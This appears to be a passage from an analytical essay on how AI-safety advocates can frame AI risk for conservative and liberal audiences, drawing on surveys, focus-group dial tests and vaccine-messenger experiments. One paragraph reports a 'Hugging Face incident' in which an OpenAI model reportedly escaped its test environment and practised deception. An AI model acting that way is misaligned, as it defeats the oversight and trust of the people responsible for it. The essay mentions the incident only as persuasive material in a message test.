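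John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, wants ordinary people to raise AI risk in their own communities. He told Transformer that advocates should welcome everyone worried about AI, including people concerned only about a local data centre. Welcoming that last group could associate the cause with one party, because the parties were 32 points apart on data centres in the Georgia poll. Concerns about job losses and children's safety carry less of that risk.

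Others have tried to reach conservatives in their own terms. In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*, Geoffrey Miller (2025) told fellow advocates that most of them lean left and were ignoring potential allies on the right. Kaj Sotala, a longtime LessWrong contributor, liked the aim but thought much of the talk demonised anyone associated with building AI instead of looking for common ground. A speech that attacks liberals or technology companies may please the people in the room, but anyone can read it later and learn which side the speaker is on.

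Changing the vocabulary is unlikely to avoid the problem. Leicht warned against relabelling AI safety as "AI security" to make it sound better to Republicans. Members of Congress would recognise the same people asking for the same limits and want to know what the difference was.

By 2026 Leicht wanted many separate organisations, each able to make the case for AI safety to a different political camp. A security-minded Republican might listen to a donor who cares about AI safety, but not to one with roots in the Democratic establishment. He also thinks that a movement with only a few organisations is easy to attack. In a Democratic primary in New York, a network funded by safety supporters spent heavily to support Alex Bores, who had championed AI safety, and one funded by the AI industry spent heavily to oppose him. Bores lost. Leicht says fights like this scare other politicians away from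 AI altogether.

### Two tests of the message

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which harms advocates should talk about. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (including human extinction). In each of 15 questions, people saw four of the messages at random and picked the most and the least compelling.

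Messages about jobs scored highest on average, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract says it came last in every group. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so some severe risks can be good subjects for conservatives.

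This method ranks messages but does not show whether any of them persuades people. Someone who finds all four convincing still has to call one the least compelling. The researchers had no comparison group and did not check whether people later signed a petition or contacted a politician. In their focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own job to political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

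Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers they have never experienced. They acknowledge having no direct evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI. They hope that anger about everyday harms will lead to testing, audits and liability rules that also help against catastrophes, but accept that it might lead only to age limits on chatbots.

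In July and August 2026, Engagious, a firm that tests campaign messages, ran focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they heard it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current harms such as job losses, then describing emerging and future dangers, and ending with specific government measures.

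The July script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced them with an account of the Hugging Face incident, including how the OpenAI model escaped its test environment and practised deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizeable persuasive effect.

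The design can't isolate the effect of the incident, though it may well have been persuasive. When Engagious added the incident, it also removed the executives, replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and admitted that the risks sound like science fiction. It didn't randomly assign people to the two scripts. Its summary doesn't include group sizes or dial scores, and Engagious itself said that the script in favour of AI contained many weak arguments.

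In July, people supported the six proposed measures, including government testing and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives accepted government regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. The tests took place before Trump's "hoax" posts, so they do not show how conservatives would respond now.

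Neither document says who paid for the research. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and their co-authors work for the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. Their paper argues for public mobilisation, and Engagious was looking for a case for safety rules that would appeal to both sides. That makes independent replication especially important.

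### The proposed messengers and the experiments

The gains from using an in-party messenger depend on who hears the message. In October 2020, Trump's endorsement of a vaccine raised intentions to take it by 10.3 points among Republicans and lowered them by 26.6 among Democrats. In an audience of only Republicans and Democrats, the average would rise only if Republicans made up more than 26.6 / (26.6 + 10.3), or about 72%. A conservative radio show might meet that condition, but a clip that spreads on social media might not. Few messengers are as divisive as Trump, so the usual threshold is probably lower.

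Republican critics of AI also have to compete with Trump, so a senator like Hawley will probably achieve more by giving Republicans reasons than by simply endorsing a position. Sherman's ordinary messengers are harder to assess. In the closest test, an endorsement from the respondent's own doctor had no clear effect on vaccination intentions, and a neighbour has less expertise than a doctor.

There is good evidence for using non-political experts as messengers. Fauci's endorsement in October 2020 and the CDC's mask guidance moved both parties in the same direction. But a few months later, Fauci's endorsement no longer had a clear benefit among unvaccinated people, so a trusted expert may be useful only briefly.

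**Joint appearances by opponents.** Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes an alliance against the 2025 ban on state AI laws that ran from Bernie Sanders to Steve Bannon. Whether seeing opponents together persuades people depends on what the audience infers. In the earlier Bayesian example, an endorsement from the other party's leader multiplied the odds that a policy was good by 0.4 / 0.7. If an endorsement from one's own leader multiplies them by 0.7 / 0.4, and the two leaders decide independently, the effects cancel, and a voter who thought the policy had a 0.6 probability of being good still thinks so.

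A joint endorsement by two opponents becomes persuasive if people think the two would rarely agree on a bad policy. Suppose there is a 20% chance that both would endorse a good policy and a 5% chance that both would endorse a bad one. Someone who was 60% sure the policy was good would be 86% sure after seeing both endorse it. But a disliked partner can also reduce support. When Trump and Fauci endorsed the vaccine together, Democrats' intentions to get vaccinated still fell by 10 points. None of the experiments described here tested politicians from opposing parties jointly warning about AI.

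Trump's speech in favour of immigrants was surprising, and it was especially persuasive to Republicans because it came from him. Company leaders who warn about their own products are surprising too, but they didn't convince the conservatives in Engagious' July groups. A commenter quoted in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are the public faces of AI safety* thinks ordinary people "smell a rat" when the two men bring up AI safety. Surprise seems to help only when listeners can't easily think of a selfish motive, and critics such as David Sacks have already suggested one for the companies' warnings. A retired executive with no shares in an AI company might be more convincing.

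Leading with information has the best experimental support, because arguments usually persuade people even when their own party's leader disagrees. The vaccine experiments also found no significant party differences in responses to factual messages. However, factual messages did not persuade unvaccinated people in September 2021, and the statements about AI that Battiston and colleagues tested had no lasting effect. A campaign built on the Hugging Face incident would therefore have to reach people before a party leader's explanation did, and keep telling them about the incident.
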